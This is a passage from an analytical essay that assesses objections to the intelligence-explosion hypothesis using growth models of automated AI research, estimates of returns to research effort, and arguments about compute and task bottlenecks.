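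*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) distinguishes intelligence from both speed and skill. It defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires new skills across a range of tasks. The measure accounts for what the system knew at the start, how much practice it had, and how far the tasks differ from what it practised. If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same practice, the more intelligent one ends up more skilled. A program that masters Go by playing millions of games is very skilled, but by this definition it may not be very intelligent.

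Thorstad suggests Chollet's definition as one option for readers who want a precise measure. It helps his case because much of what better hardware provides is more practice, which Chollet deliberately discounts, and because learning efficiency has a limit. A system that learns a game from ten matches instead of ten thousand is a thousand times as efficient, but it can't improve by another factor of a thousand, since that would mean learning from a hundredth of a match. But Chollet doesn't offer it as the "one true" definition of intelligence. A speaker in a later dialogue, *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to learning efficiency, but accepts that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence.

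Genewein and colleagues prefer a scale that Shane Legg and Hutter proposed. It averages an agent's performance over every task a computer could in principle set, with more weight on simpler tasks. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that no real computer could run. On this scale, a machine could be a thousand times as intelligent as a human only if humans score less than a thousandth of the maximum, and nobody can calculate whether they do.

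Genewein and colleagues give a practical definition of superintelligence that doesn't use a multiple of human intelligence. The system must at least reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. It should also be perhaps ten times as fast. This is a better target for the debate than "a thousand times human intelligence" because people could agree on whether a machine had met it.

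### The chip record on a logarithmic scale

Whatever scale we use to measure the machines' intelligence, an explosion depends on how much research they can do. Progress in computer chips, which earlier supported Bostrom's assumption of falling recalcitrance, can also be measured on a scale that supports Thorstad's argument.

Suppose we measure a computer's intelligence by how many times we would have to double one transistor to reach the number on its chip. The 1972 chip scores about 12 and the 2022 chip about 37. By this measure, computers became three times as intelligent in fifty years, which sounds more reasonable than 33 million times, the increase in transistor count.

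On a logarithmic scale, where each doubling adds one unit of intelligence, recalcitrance rises. The eighteenfold rise in research effort that Bloom and colleagues found means that each doubling took about 14% more effort than the one before. Thorstad's claim that recalcitrance was rising is therefore correct on this scale, though it is wrong if intelligence is measured by the number of transistors.

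Suppose AI systems take over all chip research at the 2022 level. A doubling takes two years at the present effort and difficulty, and difficulty keeps rising by 14% with each doubling. The table shows whether progress would fade under four assumptions about research effort.

| Research effort | First doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays constant | 2.1 years | 7.2 years | 42 years |
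| Rises in proportion to the logarithmic score | 2.1 years | 5.7 years | 36 years |
| Rises by 14% with each doubling | 2 years | 2 years | 20 years |
| Rises in proportion to the number of AI copies the chips can run | 1.5 years | 4 days | 3.6 years |

The second row applies Bostrom's assumption that effort rises in proportion to intelligence. One doubling raises the score from 37 to 38, which adds less than 3% to the effort, but the next doubling is 14% harder. Progress therefore slows, as Thorstad says it would.

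But chips with twice the capacity could run about twice as many copies of the same AI. If that doubles the research effort, progress accelerates even though recalcitrance is still rising, because effort rises much faster. In the last row, the logarithmic score reaches infinity about five days after the tenth doubling. These dates are not a forecast, since no factory could produce a new generation of chips in four days.

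In every row the score rises from 37 to 47, which is a 27% increase on the logarithmic scale and a thousandfold increase in transistors. The choice of measure doesn't change any of the dates. The logarithmic scale slows growth only if research effort is tied to the score, and there is little reason to assume that when more chips can run more researchers. The pace of growth therefore depends mainly on how fast research effort grows. Whether twice as many copies would do close to twice as much research is a separate question, but on this record each doubling would need to produce only 14% more research to keep up the pace of Moore's law.

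Thorstad's objection is stronger against claims about individual machines. The strong singularity hypothesis is about machines that far exceed humans in intelligence, and a thousand copies of an AI researcher are not one machine a thousand times as intelligent. Anyone who defends the hypothesis by citing the number of copies still has to explain how the copies' research would produce such machines.

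Models of self-improvement can partly avoid the problem of scale. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) treats its measure of research capability only as a "local coordinate" that marks how far an AI research system has progressed. The model compares how much a small advance raises the productivity of later research with how much harder it makes the next advance.

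## If good ideas become harder to find, must self-improvement slow down?

Thorstad's second objection is that research gets harder as it goes on. He compares it to fishing in a deep pond without putting any fish back. The fish caught first live near the surface and bite easily. The remaining fish are shrewder and live deeper, so the time between catches grows from minutes to hours, days or weeks.

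Thorstad accepts that research productivity may hold steady or even rise at first, but says that in most fields it eventually falls. His main example is Moore's law, which Bloom and colleagues found took an eighteenfold rise in research effort to sustain. He also cites drugs and crops. US regulators approved over forty drugs per billion dollars of research spending in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s, adjusted for inflation. Developed countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, yet crop yields grew 15% more slowly, so each dollar bought only about half as much growth by the end.

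The drug figures show the steepest fall, but a shortage of ideas may explain only part of it. Since 1962 the United States has required companies to prove that a new drug works, and the trials are expensive. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) give a similar warning about patent counts in *Estimating Idea Production*: a change in the law can alter the count even when research has not changed. The evidence on chips and crops is harder to attribute to other causes, and together the three cases reasonably support the view that research usually gets harder.

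### Why machines would face the same difficulty

Artificial researchers might escape one cause of the decline. Human scientists have to learn more and more before they can contribute anything new, whereas machines store knowledge very well. Thorstad grants this, but replies that the easy discoveries go first whoever does the research, because fishing-out is "a feature of problems, not agents".

He seems right about this. An AI looking for a faster algorithm faces the same mathematics as a human, and if humans have already found the obvious improvements, only the less obvious ones remain. Greater intelligence or a better memory would help it do more research in a day, but would not replace the obvious improvements that have already been found.

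But the pace of progress also depends on how much research gets done. If each discovery takes twice as much work as the last, three times as many researchers will still make the next one faster. Human researchers are slow to train, and companies can hire only so many. In AI research, a discovery can itself increase the workforce available for the next one.

Thorstad overlooked this in a blog post when he inferred that if each doubling of intelligence was harder than the last, progress would steadily slow even with AI systems doing all the research. His published paper avoids that mistake. It correctly warns that small declines compound over many cycles, but growth in the workforce compounds over the same cycles.

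### How a growing workforce changes the result

Economists describe the balance between effort and difficulty with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995. For AI research we can write it as:

rate of change of A = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is now software efficiency, meaning how much AI work a fixed stock of computing hardware yields. L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant that sets the overall pace. The other two symbols describe the two effects in dispute:

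- λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, doubling the staff doubles the speed of progress. If researchers duplicate each other's work or have to wait for each other's results, λ is lower. At 0.6, doubling the staff raises the speed by only about 52%.
- β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a fixed staff can keep up the same percentage growth for ever. If β is above 0, each doubling of A takes them 2^β times as long as the one before, which is 32% longer when β is 0.4.

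With a fixed human staff, growth therefore slows whenever β is above 0, just as Thorstad says.

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research. The economics of ideas differs here from the economics of machines. As an essay in the magazine Asterisk explains, someone who builds a second factory has to pay for more workers and equipment but can reuse the original designs. In the same way, a single software improvement makes every copy of an AI cheaper to run. If software efficiency doubles, the same computers can run twice as many artificial researchers. So L equals computing power multiplied by A, and with computing power held constant the equation becomes:

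rate of change of A = constant × A^(1+λ−β)

This has the same form as the growth equation introduced earlier, with the exponent p equal to 1 + λ − β. Growth is faster than exponential if λ is greater than β, exponential if they are equal, and slower if λ is smaller. Researchers usually state this in terms of the ratio λ/β, which they call the returns to research effort, or r. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a summary of Erdil and colleagues' work by the research group that employed them, explains that software efficiency would grow hyperbolically if r were above 1. Below 1, progress would gradually slow. (Ord also uses the letter r in his paper, but for a different exponent.)

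In the simplest case, where λ is 1, r is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is 2, doubling cumulative research effort makes the software four times as efficient.

The table below compares automated research with research by a fixed human staff. In every row, the first doubling of software efficiency takes 12 months.

| Who does the research | λ | β | Each doubling, compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
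|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems | 0.6 | 0.4 | 13% shorter | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |
| AI systems | 0.4 | 0.6 | 15% longer | 3.5 years | 20 years |
| Fixed human staff | any | 0.4 | 32% longer | 12 years | 47 years |
| Fixed human staff | any | 0.6 | 52% longer | 42 years | 122 years |

Ideas get harder to find in every row, yet progress accelerates in the first, where r is 1.5 and infinitely many doublings would fit into about 93 months. Swapping the two exponents lowers r to about 0.67, and progress slows. Even then, the growing workforce makes up for part of the difficulty, so a thousandfold rise takes 20 years, compared with 122 years for human researchers facing the same difficulty.

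So if r is below 1, growth cannot keep accelerating, but it could still produce very large gains within a few decades. How much growth it would take to justify safety concerns is a separate question. The equation also leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments and any tasks that AI systems cannot do. Either could slow progress even if r were high.

### What other fields suggest about r

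The quickest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of output by the growth rate of research effort. Erdil and colleagues do this for the whole US economy, using Bloom and colleagues' figures for 1948 to 2014. Productivity, meaning the output from a given amount of labour and capital, grew by 1.41% a year while research effort grew by 5.15%, which gives an r of about 0.27. Bloom and colleagues' own method gives about 0.32, so doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by only a quarter. If AI research had a similar r, self-improvement would slow down sharply.

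Chips are very different. Research effort rose eighteenfold, a little over four doublings, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled more than 21 times, so r is about 5. Counting only Intel's research, which grew much faster, lowers r to about 2.5. Moore's law is Thorstad's leading example of falling research productivity. Productivity did fall, but the returns were still far above the threshold.

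The example shows that research productivity can fall even when returns are well above 1. This doesn't mean that automated chip research would explode, because the spending behind these figures also paid for laboratories and equipment.

Another problem is that Erdil and colleagues couldn't use the figures for the whole economy to estimate λ and β separately, because research effort and productivity both rose too smoothly to tell their effects apart. The correlation between them was 0.974, so 67 years of data held about as much information as three independent observations. When they refitted the model to 100 resampled versions of the data, six gave a negative λ, which would mean that adding researchers slowed progress.

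They conclude that the data provide only weak evidence that this measure of research effort affects productivity at all. If research is assumed to drive productivity, the data still give a usable estimate of r, which they put at about 0.25, but that assumption needs support from elsewhere. This weakens one of the best-known sources for the claim that ideas are getting harder to find, but it doesn't show that they are getting easier.

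### Chess and other software

Erdil and colleagues then looked at software, which is closer to AI research. Their best data come from Stockfish, a chess program that volunteers have improved continually since before 2013. The developers record how many Elo points each new version gains. Doubling the computing power adds about 99 points, so the researchers could convert each gain into an equivalent saving in computing power. They measured research effort by the number of tests the developers ran each day to see whether proposed changes made the program stronger.

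They estimated λ at 0.39, β at 0.48 and r at 0.825, with a standard error of 0.15. The estimate of r is only a little more than one standard error below the threshold of 1, so the data don't rule out a value above it. Even if these estimates are right, progress would slow only gradually. If AI systems did all the research, each doubling would take about 6% longer than the last. If the first doubling took a year, ten would take about 13 years, compared with ten years at a steady pace.

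Chess also shows how inaccurate the quick method can be. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23%, so dividing the first rate by the second gives 2.4, almost three times the more careful estimate. The quick method works well when effort and efficiency have both grown steadily for a long time. Stockfish's efficiency jumped in 2020, when the developers added a neural network, and effort did not grow steadily either.

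Even the careful estimate depends on the assumption that tests cause progress. Developers may instead run more tests when progress looks promising, and Erdil and colleagues found no good way to separate the two effects. Because each test is a computer experiment, the estimate is also better evidence of the value of extra experiments than of extra researchers.

For four other kinds of software, they had only an average rate of improvement over several years. They measured effort by the number of people who had published papers on the subject. With so little data, they used a Bayesian method, which starts with a wide range of possible values and narrows it in the light of the evidence. At the start, the range that had a 90% chance of containing r ran from 0.027 to 37.5. It ended up as follows:

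| Software | Period | Efficiency doubled every | Central estimate of r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers (programs for logic puzzles) | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming (a method for planning problems) | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

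All four central estimates are above 1, but only the range for SAT solvers excludes values below 1. That estimate is weakly supported because nobody directly measured the two-year doubling time it uses. The figure was inferred from a finding that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware, and from the usual two years for Moore's law.

Epoch AI gives more weight to the chess result because the data are much better. It also points out that some of the other figures measure the wrong thing for this purpose. The equation for automated research uses the computing power needed to run a trained system, since that determines how many copies the hardware can support. The computer-vision figure measures the computing power needed to train a system, and the reinforcement-learning figure measures how many examples a system needs, so the threshold of 1 doesn't strictly apply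 to either.

These results have led to different conclusions. Epoch AI considers it very plausible that r is above 1 for software, but says the data are not strong evidence for an explosion through software alone. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, treats hyperbolic growth in software as plausible enough to prepare for. The two positions are compatible, because such growth can be worth preparing for even without strong evidence that it will happen.

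### Newer estimates for AI research

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill updated this work in November 2025 and added language models, the type of AI behind today's chatbots and coding agents. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report that Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r are between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% ranges are 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning, and 1.07 to 3.21 for language models. Only the range for language models is entirely above the threshold, and its lower end is just above it.

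But counting papers is a poor way to measure work on language models, since it misses ideas from other fields. The transformer, the design behind most language models, uses a technique that owes a lot to research on computer vision. Ho and Whitfill therefore also looked at how fast OpenAI's staff and spending on computing power had grown since late 2022. Those growth rates give an r of about 0.96, slightly below the threshold of 1. But OpenAI also benefits from research done elsewhere, and total research effort has probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's. If so, the true r is higher. Changing how we measure research effort is thus enough to move the estimate across the threshold.

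Chan and colleagues, who include researchers from universities and several leading AI companies, calculate what the higher estimates would mean. Averaging Ho and Whitfill's estimates across their three fields gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so each doubling of software efficiency takes 76% as long as the one before. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace. If AI systems did all the research and nothing else held them back, progress would reach ten times today's pace after about a year and a half.

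The year and a half depends heavily on the difference between λ and β, which determines how fast progress accelerates. Their ratio, r, determines whether it accelerates at all. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation could affect the economy, uses an r of 1.25, not much lower than Chan and colleagues' 1.39, which it takes from Erdil and colleagues' work. But it combines a λ of 0.4 with a β of 0.32, so each doubling of software efficiency takes about 95% as long as the last. Starting from the same 4.5-month doubling time, progress would take more than six years to become ten times as fast. Software efficiency would have to rise more than a trillionfold on the way, compared with about 370-fold on Chan and colleagues' figures.

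A λ of 1.40 is also hard to believe. It implies that twice as many researchers make progress more than two and a half times as fast, even though some of them will duplicate each other's work. Erdil and colleagues cite a review of earlier studies that found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding research effort. There is too little data on AI to reliably estimate λ and β separately, though it gives some idea of their ratio.

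Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models produced about half a million tokens in the equivalent of a researcher's working day. By this estimate, an AI as good as a human expert and as cheap to run as today's systems could do the work of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten.

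Suppose this workforce replaces 2,000 human researchers, a ten-thousandfold increase. With a λ of 1.40, the first doubling of software efficiency would take about half a minute instead of 4.5 months. Even with a λ of 0.4, it would take less than four days. Nobody could run the necessary experiments in half a minute, and Chan and colleagues don't claim otherwise. They warn that economists have checked equations of this kind only against growth of a few percent a year.

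They give several reasons why the true r could differ from the estimates:

- Computing power grew very quickly during the same years. Some of the progress that the estimates attribute to researchers may have depended on it, which would make r too high.
- Most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, such as better tools for it to use, which would make r too low.
- A more capable AI may be worth more than its share of extra researchers. If no number of mediocre researchers can replace one genius, improvements in quality would expand the effective workforce faster than the equation allows.

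Nobody knows how large these errors are, and they may not cancel out. Current estimates don't establish whether r is above 1 for AI research, but they make it hard to insist that it must be below 1.

### Do copies add as much as new researchers?

Kirk-Giannini and Davidson defended the singularity hypothesis against recent sceptics in a draft paper with its own growth model. Like the calculations above, the model accounts for ideas becoming harder to find, and they use it to work out when automated research would outpace that difficulty. Its parameter γ (gamma) sets how quickly the effective research workforce grows as hardware and software improve. They set γ to 1 by default, so doubling the AI work a company can run doubles its research workforce.

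A commenter compared the draft with Erdil and colleagues' paper and found two discrepancies. The draft gave the lower end of the range for computer vision as 0.082 instead of 0.82, and it gave an r of 1.51 for linear programming, where the paper's central estimate is 1.08. Kirk-Giannini acknowledged the misplaced decimal point and a second error, in the figure for reinforcement learning. He had meant to use the results of the quick method throughout, which is why he gave 1.51 for linear programming, but for reinforcement learning he had used the central estimate of 1.58 instead of the quick result, 1.66.

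Neither slip helped his case, since correcting them raises both numbers. His choice of method is more questionable. Kirk-Giannini preferred the quick results because they seemed less likely to suffer from errors in the choice of model. But Erdil and colleagues recommend the Bayesian results even when data are scarce, because they say the quick method makes the same assumptions about the model and has further problems. For linear programming, one method puts returns comfortably above the threshold and the other puts them barely above it.

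The same commenter objected to setting γ at 1. OpenAI's results show that a model needs exponentially more computing power for steady gains in accuracy, so doubling the computing power doesn't make its answers twice as good. New human researchers also bring different training, backgrounds and ideas, while copies of an AI are all the same.

Kirk-Giannini replied that the accuracy figures concern a single task, whereas copies of an AI researcher would work on many tasks in parallel. This answers the first point well. If a laboratory has a thousand experiments to analyse, a thousand copies can take one each, even if none does it better than the original would have.

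To answer the second, he imagined a talented researcher called Ava, and asked whether a laboratory would gain more from copying her many times or from hiring the same number of other engineers. The copies would start with no new ideas, but they could retrain and specialise, as human engineers do. Hiring, by contrast, would draw on a limited pool of talent, so each new engineer would tend to be less able than the last. He concluded that γ was probably close to 1.

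The commenter accepted that a few copies of Ava might add almost their full share, but thought returns would then diminish because a company staffed entirely by Avas would have all her blind spots. The commenter also argued that science advances through collaboration and fierce disagreement, and that asking a chatbot for research ideas five times doesn't produce ideas that are five times as good.

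Copies of an AI system should be almost as useful as new people for running experiments, fixing bugs and testing thousands of small changes, because this work mainly needs more workers. They should be less useful for deciding which unusual idea to pursue, because they will tend to choose the same one. A company could reduce this problem by training its copies on different material or by using several different models, but it would have to use some of its computing power to do so.

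The estimates of r come from decades in which the number of human researchers grew. If later recruits were less able than earlier ones, the estimates understate the value of adding researchers of constant quality. Erdil and colleagues mention that the latest researcher hired may be less productive than the average one. Copying an AI researcher would avoid that decline in quality but lose the variety that came with human recruits, and we can't determine from estimates based on human researchers which effect is larger.

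If the effective workforce grows as A^γ, where A is software efficiency and hardware is held constant, progress accelerates only when r is greater than 1/γ. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9, so γ would have to be above 0.83 at the lower end and above 0.53 at the upper end. If γ were 0.5, doubling software efficiency would expand the effective workforce by about 41%, and r would have to exceed 2, which is higher than any of these estimates. Progress could therefore still accelerate if some of the benefit of using copies were lost, but not if much of it were.

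*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a review of economic models, reaches a similar conclusion. Automating research could speed up growth if researchers can do much of it in parallel, but otherwise growth might stay within bounds even with full automation. By contrast, Forethought's simulations make AI research labour proportional to the level of the software, which in effect assumes that γ is 1.

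### The estimate that both arguments need

Chalmers and Bostrom both made assumptions about these numbers without estimating them. In the growth model, the steady exponential growth Chalmers describes requires r to be exactly 1, or higher if something else slows growth. His comparison of Turing with an average person doesn't show whether r is 0.5, 1 or 2.

His timescale is generous enough that his conclusion could survive some slowdown. With the exponents in the second row of the first table, where r is only 0.67, software efficiency rises a hundredfold in about ten years. That would be fast enough for his conclusion only if it meant a hundredfold rise in intelligence, and not just in the number of copies.

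Bostrom's illustration, in which intelligence becomes infinite after eighteen months, needs stronger assumptions. It sets λ at 1 and β at 0, so a fixed amount of effort produces the same percentage improvement for ever, with no fishing-out at all. The history of computer chips suggests a β of about 0.2 if λ is 1, which is low enough that most of his result still holds. In the best data on software, which come from chess, β is larger than λ. Bostrom gave no data on software, although his fastest take-offs depend on it.

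Erdil and colleagues published their estimates ten years after Bostrom's book and fourteen years after Chalmers's paper, so neither could have used them. Their work is also better evidence than a single comparison between two people. The computer-vision figures, for example, cover about thirteen doublings, a rise of nearly ten-thousandfold. But a rapidly growing workforce of human researchers produced those doublings, and a high r in the past does not guarantee a high r later. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches its limits, and that nobody knows how far away those limits are.

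Thorstad's argument needs an estimate too, because his examples support only the claim that β is above 0, which most people who build these models already accept. To show that harder ideas would stop growth from accelerating once AI systems did the research, he would have to show that β is greater than λ, or that copies add much less than new researchers do. Unless he shows one of these, fishing-out is a reason to expect slower growth than Bostrom's illustration suggests, but it doesn't refute an intelligence explosion.

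## Can one bottleneck stop the process?

An r above 1 means accelerating progress only if AI systems can do all the research and nothing else holds them back. Thorstad's third objection is that something else probably will hold them back. An algorithm consists of smaller processes, such as searching, computing and storing data. If a tenth of its running time goes to processes that engineers can't speed up, the algorithm can run at most ten times faster, however much they speed up the rest.

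Suppose a job takes ten hours and engineers reduce nine of them to almost nothing. One hour remains, so the job can never run more than ten times faster. Most of the gain comes early. Making the nine hours a hundred times faster speeds up the whole job 9.2 times, and making them a million times faster raises that to almost ten.

Thorstad applies the same reasoning to self-improvement as a whole. Better hardware requires mines, factories, specialised equipment and a lot of energy, and he finds it implausible that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight. If even one is hard to improve, it may delay everything else.

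The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the slow share of the work never shrinks and that nobody can reorganise the job to need less of it. Thorstad credits the argument to the economists Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. In their models, the conclusion depends heavily on both assumptions.

### How easily can one input replace another?

AI research needs both thinking and computing power for experiments. If thinking becomes abundant, a laboratory might need fewer experiments because it can plan them better. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), to measure how easily one input can replace another. Suppose researchers' wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing power. If laboratories respond by using 2% more computing power per researcher, σ is 2, and if they don't change the mix, σ is 0.

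Inputs are complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1. The table below shows why the difference matters for a laboratory where researchers and computing power start out equally important. The number of researchers increases ten-thousandfold, as if 20 million AI researchers replaced 2,000 people, while computing power for experiments stays the same.

| Elasticity of substitution | Research output rises to | Limit with unlimited researchers |
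|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 times (no change) | 1 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.8 | 11 times | 16 times |
| 1 | 100 times | none |
| 2 | about 2,550 times | none |

When σ is below 1, research output has a ceiling no matter how many researchers there are. In Thorstad's example, σ is 0.5 because the times of the separate steps add up. If σ were 0.8, speeding up the same nine-tenths without limit could make the process ten thousand times faster. Any complement can therefore be a bottleneck that limits output, but the limit may be anywhere from just above the present level to far beyond it.

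Aghion and colleagues think it is natural to assume that machines and researchers are complements. If machines could easily substitute for researchers, they argue, ordinary investment in machines would make growth explode even without further automation. Charles Jones points out in *AI and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer gives each of us 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, but we are not 100 million times more productive. He concludes that such "weak links" are likely to slow any acceleration that AI causes.

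This is good evidence about the economy as a whole, where computers can't drive lorries or build houses by themselves, but weaker evidence about software research, most of which already happens on computers. Benjamin Jones (2025) argues that the effect of AI on any field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. These factors can differ greatly between fields, so AI might transform software design while making much less difference to cancer treatment.

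### Bottlenecks that shrink

When AI takes over some research tasks, the people who did them can move to the tasks that remain. In the ten-hour job, if ten times as many people work on the last hour and divide it perfectly, it takes six minutes. The maximum speed then rises from ten times the original to a hundred times.

Adding people doesn't speed up tasks that they can't share. Ten times as many people can't make a training run finish ten times sooner. Epoch AI has published an argument that standard growth models ignore this problem, because they assume that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion however many there already are. The argument is that this assumption is implausible for the enormous numbers of researchers that automation would provide, but that automation would still probably produce a technological explosion.

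The share of tasks that only people can do may also keep falling. Aghion and colleagues compare a single burst of automation with automation that continues indefinitely. A single burst speeds up research for a while, but in their standard case long-run growth returns to its old rate because human researchers still limit it. If AI instead takes over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year, research effort can grow exponentially with a constant number of people, because each remaining task gets more of them. This can happen even though AI never takes over the last task. For example, if AI takes over half of the remaining tasks each year, after ten years people do less than 0.1% of the original tasks, with about a thousand times as many people for each one.

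This example has a bottleneck at every moment, but growth never permanently stops. For Thorstad's objection to rule out sustained growth, some essential task must stay slow permanently, or the share of slow tasks must shrink too gradually. Aghion and colleagues assume a rate of automation and don't establish how quickly that share will shrink. The steady exponential growth in this example is also not yet an explosion.

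### Wider automation and cheaper automation

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) presents a model in which AI progress determines how fast automation spreads. The model addresses an odd feature of the standard equation, which treats a better researcher as equivalent to a larger number of worse ones. This implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

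Tadepalli instead divides research into tasks and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. Tadepalli holds the number of human researchers and the stock of computing hardware fixed.

An explosion requires rapid growth in both the share of research tasks that AI systems can do and the number of systems running. A laboratory might have 100 human researchers and enough computing power to run AI systems equivalent to another 900. With 90% of tasks automated, it would do as much research as 1,000 people. Automating 99% would add nothing, because the same computing power would be spread over more tasks. If the laboratory had unlimited AI systems that could still do only 90% of tasks, the 100 people doing the rest would limit its output to that of about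 37,000 researchers, using Tadepalli's central estimate of 0.61 for the elasticity of substitution between tasks.

The model expresses the two requirements as ratios, which must both be above 1:

efficiency returns = λη ÷ β

capability returns = λμ ÷ ((1 − σ)β)

As before, λ measures how much extra research effort helps and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. When the level of AI technology rises by 1%, efficiency rises by η% and the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks by μ%. A higher σ makes the second condition easier to meet, because slow human tasks then hold back the rest less.

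To estimate efficiency returns, Tadepalli divides the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research staff. Four pooled sources suggest that efficiency rises about 2.5-fold a year, while staff numbers at leading laboratories have risen about 2.4-fold. By this estimate, efficiency doubles 1.07 times for each doubling of staff.

Capability is harder to measure, because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks showing which ones AI can do. Tadepalli uses METR's measure of the length of task a model can complete half the time. That length has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth to software. Tadepalli then uses the human completion times of 96 of METR's tasks to estimate how much work becomes automatable as the length grows. On this estimate, each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the remaining human work.

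Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each uncertain input from a range of plausible values. The results were:

| | Central estimate | 95% range | Share of simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both | | | 49% |

The 49% depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs, so, as Tadepalli says, it is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. It does show how close the efficiency condition is to the threshold. In the central case, reducing efficiency returns by only 7% would rule out an explosion.

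The four estimates of efficiency progress also vary widely. The fastest is based on the falling price of reaching a fixed score on a science test, and would by itself give efficiency returns of about 1.36. The slowest includes only improvements that don't depend on model size, and would give about 0.1. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether the simulations produce an explosion, while learning everything else would remove 24%.

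The capability estimate looks safer. Its median across the simulations is 2.01, which is lower than the central estimate but still well above 1. Even if σ were 0, so that no task could make up for another, capability returns would be about 1.35 with the other parameters at their central values. This is a substantial argument against the worry that a few human tasks will hold everything back.

However, the reply assumes that a task's difficulty for AI depends only on how long the task takes people. Choosing a promising research direction might take an expert an afternoon and still be harder to automate than a month of programming. The model also assumes that the human share keeps shrinking towards zero at a constant rate relative to AI progress. This assumption rules out any task that only people will ever be able to do, but evidence from tasks that models have recently learned to do can't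 show that no such task exists.

Tadepalli's model also covers only the computing power used to run AI researchers. It leaves out the computing power for training new models and running experiments, which Tadepalli calls one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. A laboratory could meet both conditions in the model and still have millions of AI researchers waiting for experiments to finish.

### Do experiments need ever more computing power?

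Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily research labour can replace the computing power used for experiments. They assembled 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. They checked how computing power per employee changed as wages rose relative to the price of computing.

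Their theory shows why σ matters so much. Suppose AI systems can do everything human researchers do, but the amount of hardware is fixed. The condition for an explosion depends on σ:

- If σ is above 1, an explosion requires r to be above 1, as in the simpler models.
- If σ is exactly 1, r has to be higher. For example, if computing power accounts for half of research costs, r must be above 2.
- If σ is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to become easier to find as research advances. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

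They estimated σ in two ways and got opposite answers. Their baseline model counts the total computing power available for research and gives a σ of 2.58, so labour and computing power are strong substitutes. Their "frontier experiments" model counts the experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models, and gives a σ of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in their theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, and a σ of 0 would make labour and experiments perfect complements.

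The answer reverses because computing became much cheaper while the leading models became much larger. With a σ of 2.58, if the price of computing fell tenfold relative to wages, a company would use about 380 times as much computing per researcher. In the baseline model, such an increase looks like a company readily replacing researchers with computing.

But suppose its largest training run has also become 380 times as big. If its staff hasn't grown, the company can run only as many full-scale experiments as before, and each costs 38 times as much relative to wages. If it keeps buying the same number at that price, it apparently can't do without them. In the frontier-experiments model, the same spending is therefore evidence that labour is a poor substitute.

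Neither estimate is strong. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing over most of the period, so they assumed it was always one-third of the computing power used for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of frontier experiments constant. They acknowledge that this could make the frontier-experiments estimate badly wrong.

The baseline estimate isn't secure either. It falls to 1.49 when they use only data from 2020 onwards, with a standard error of 0.67, so it could easily be below 1. It falls to 0.89 when they calculate computing prices differently. They describe this result as qualitatively similar to the others, but it is below the threshold of 1 in their own theory.

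Even a precise estimate would describe only modest changes in the mix of researchers and computing power, but an automated laboratory might have ten thousand times as many researchers for the same hardware. If extra planning could replace half the experiments a laboratory runs today, that wouldn't show that it could replace nearly all of them.

The disagreement depends on whether small experiments are a good guide to what works in large models. If researchers can learn the same thing from an experiment a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand times as many. But this is a one-off gain, so to remove the bottleneck, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating from small experiments. More efficient algorithms don't help by themselves, because they increase what a company can do with its experiments and its largest training runs in the same proportion.

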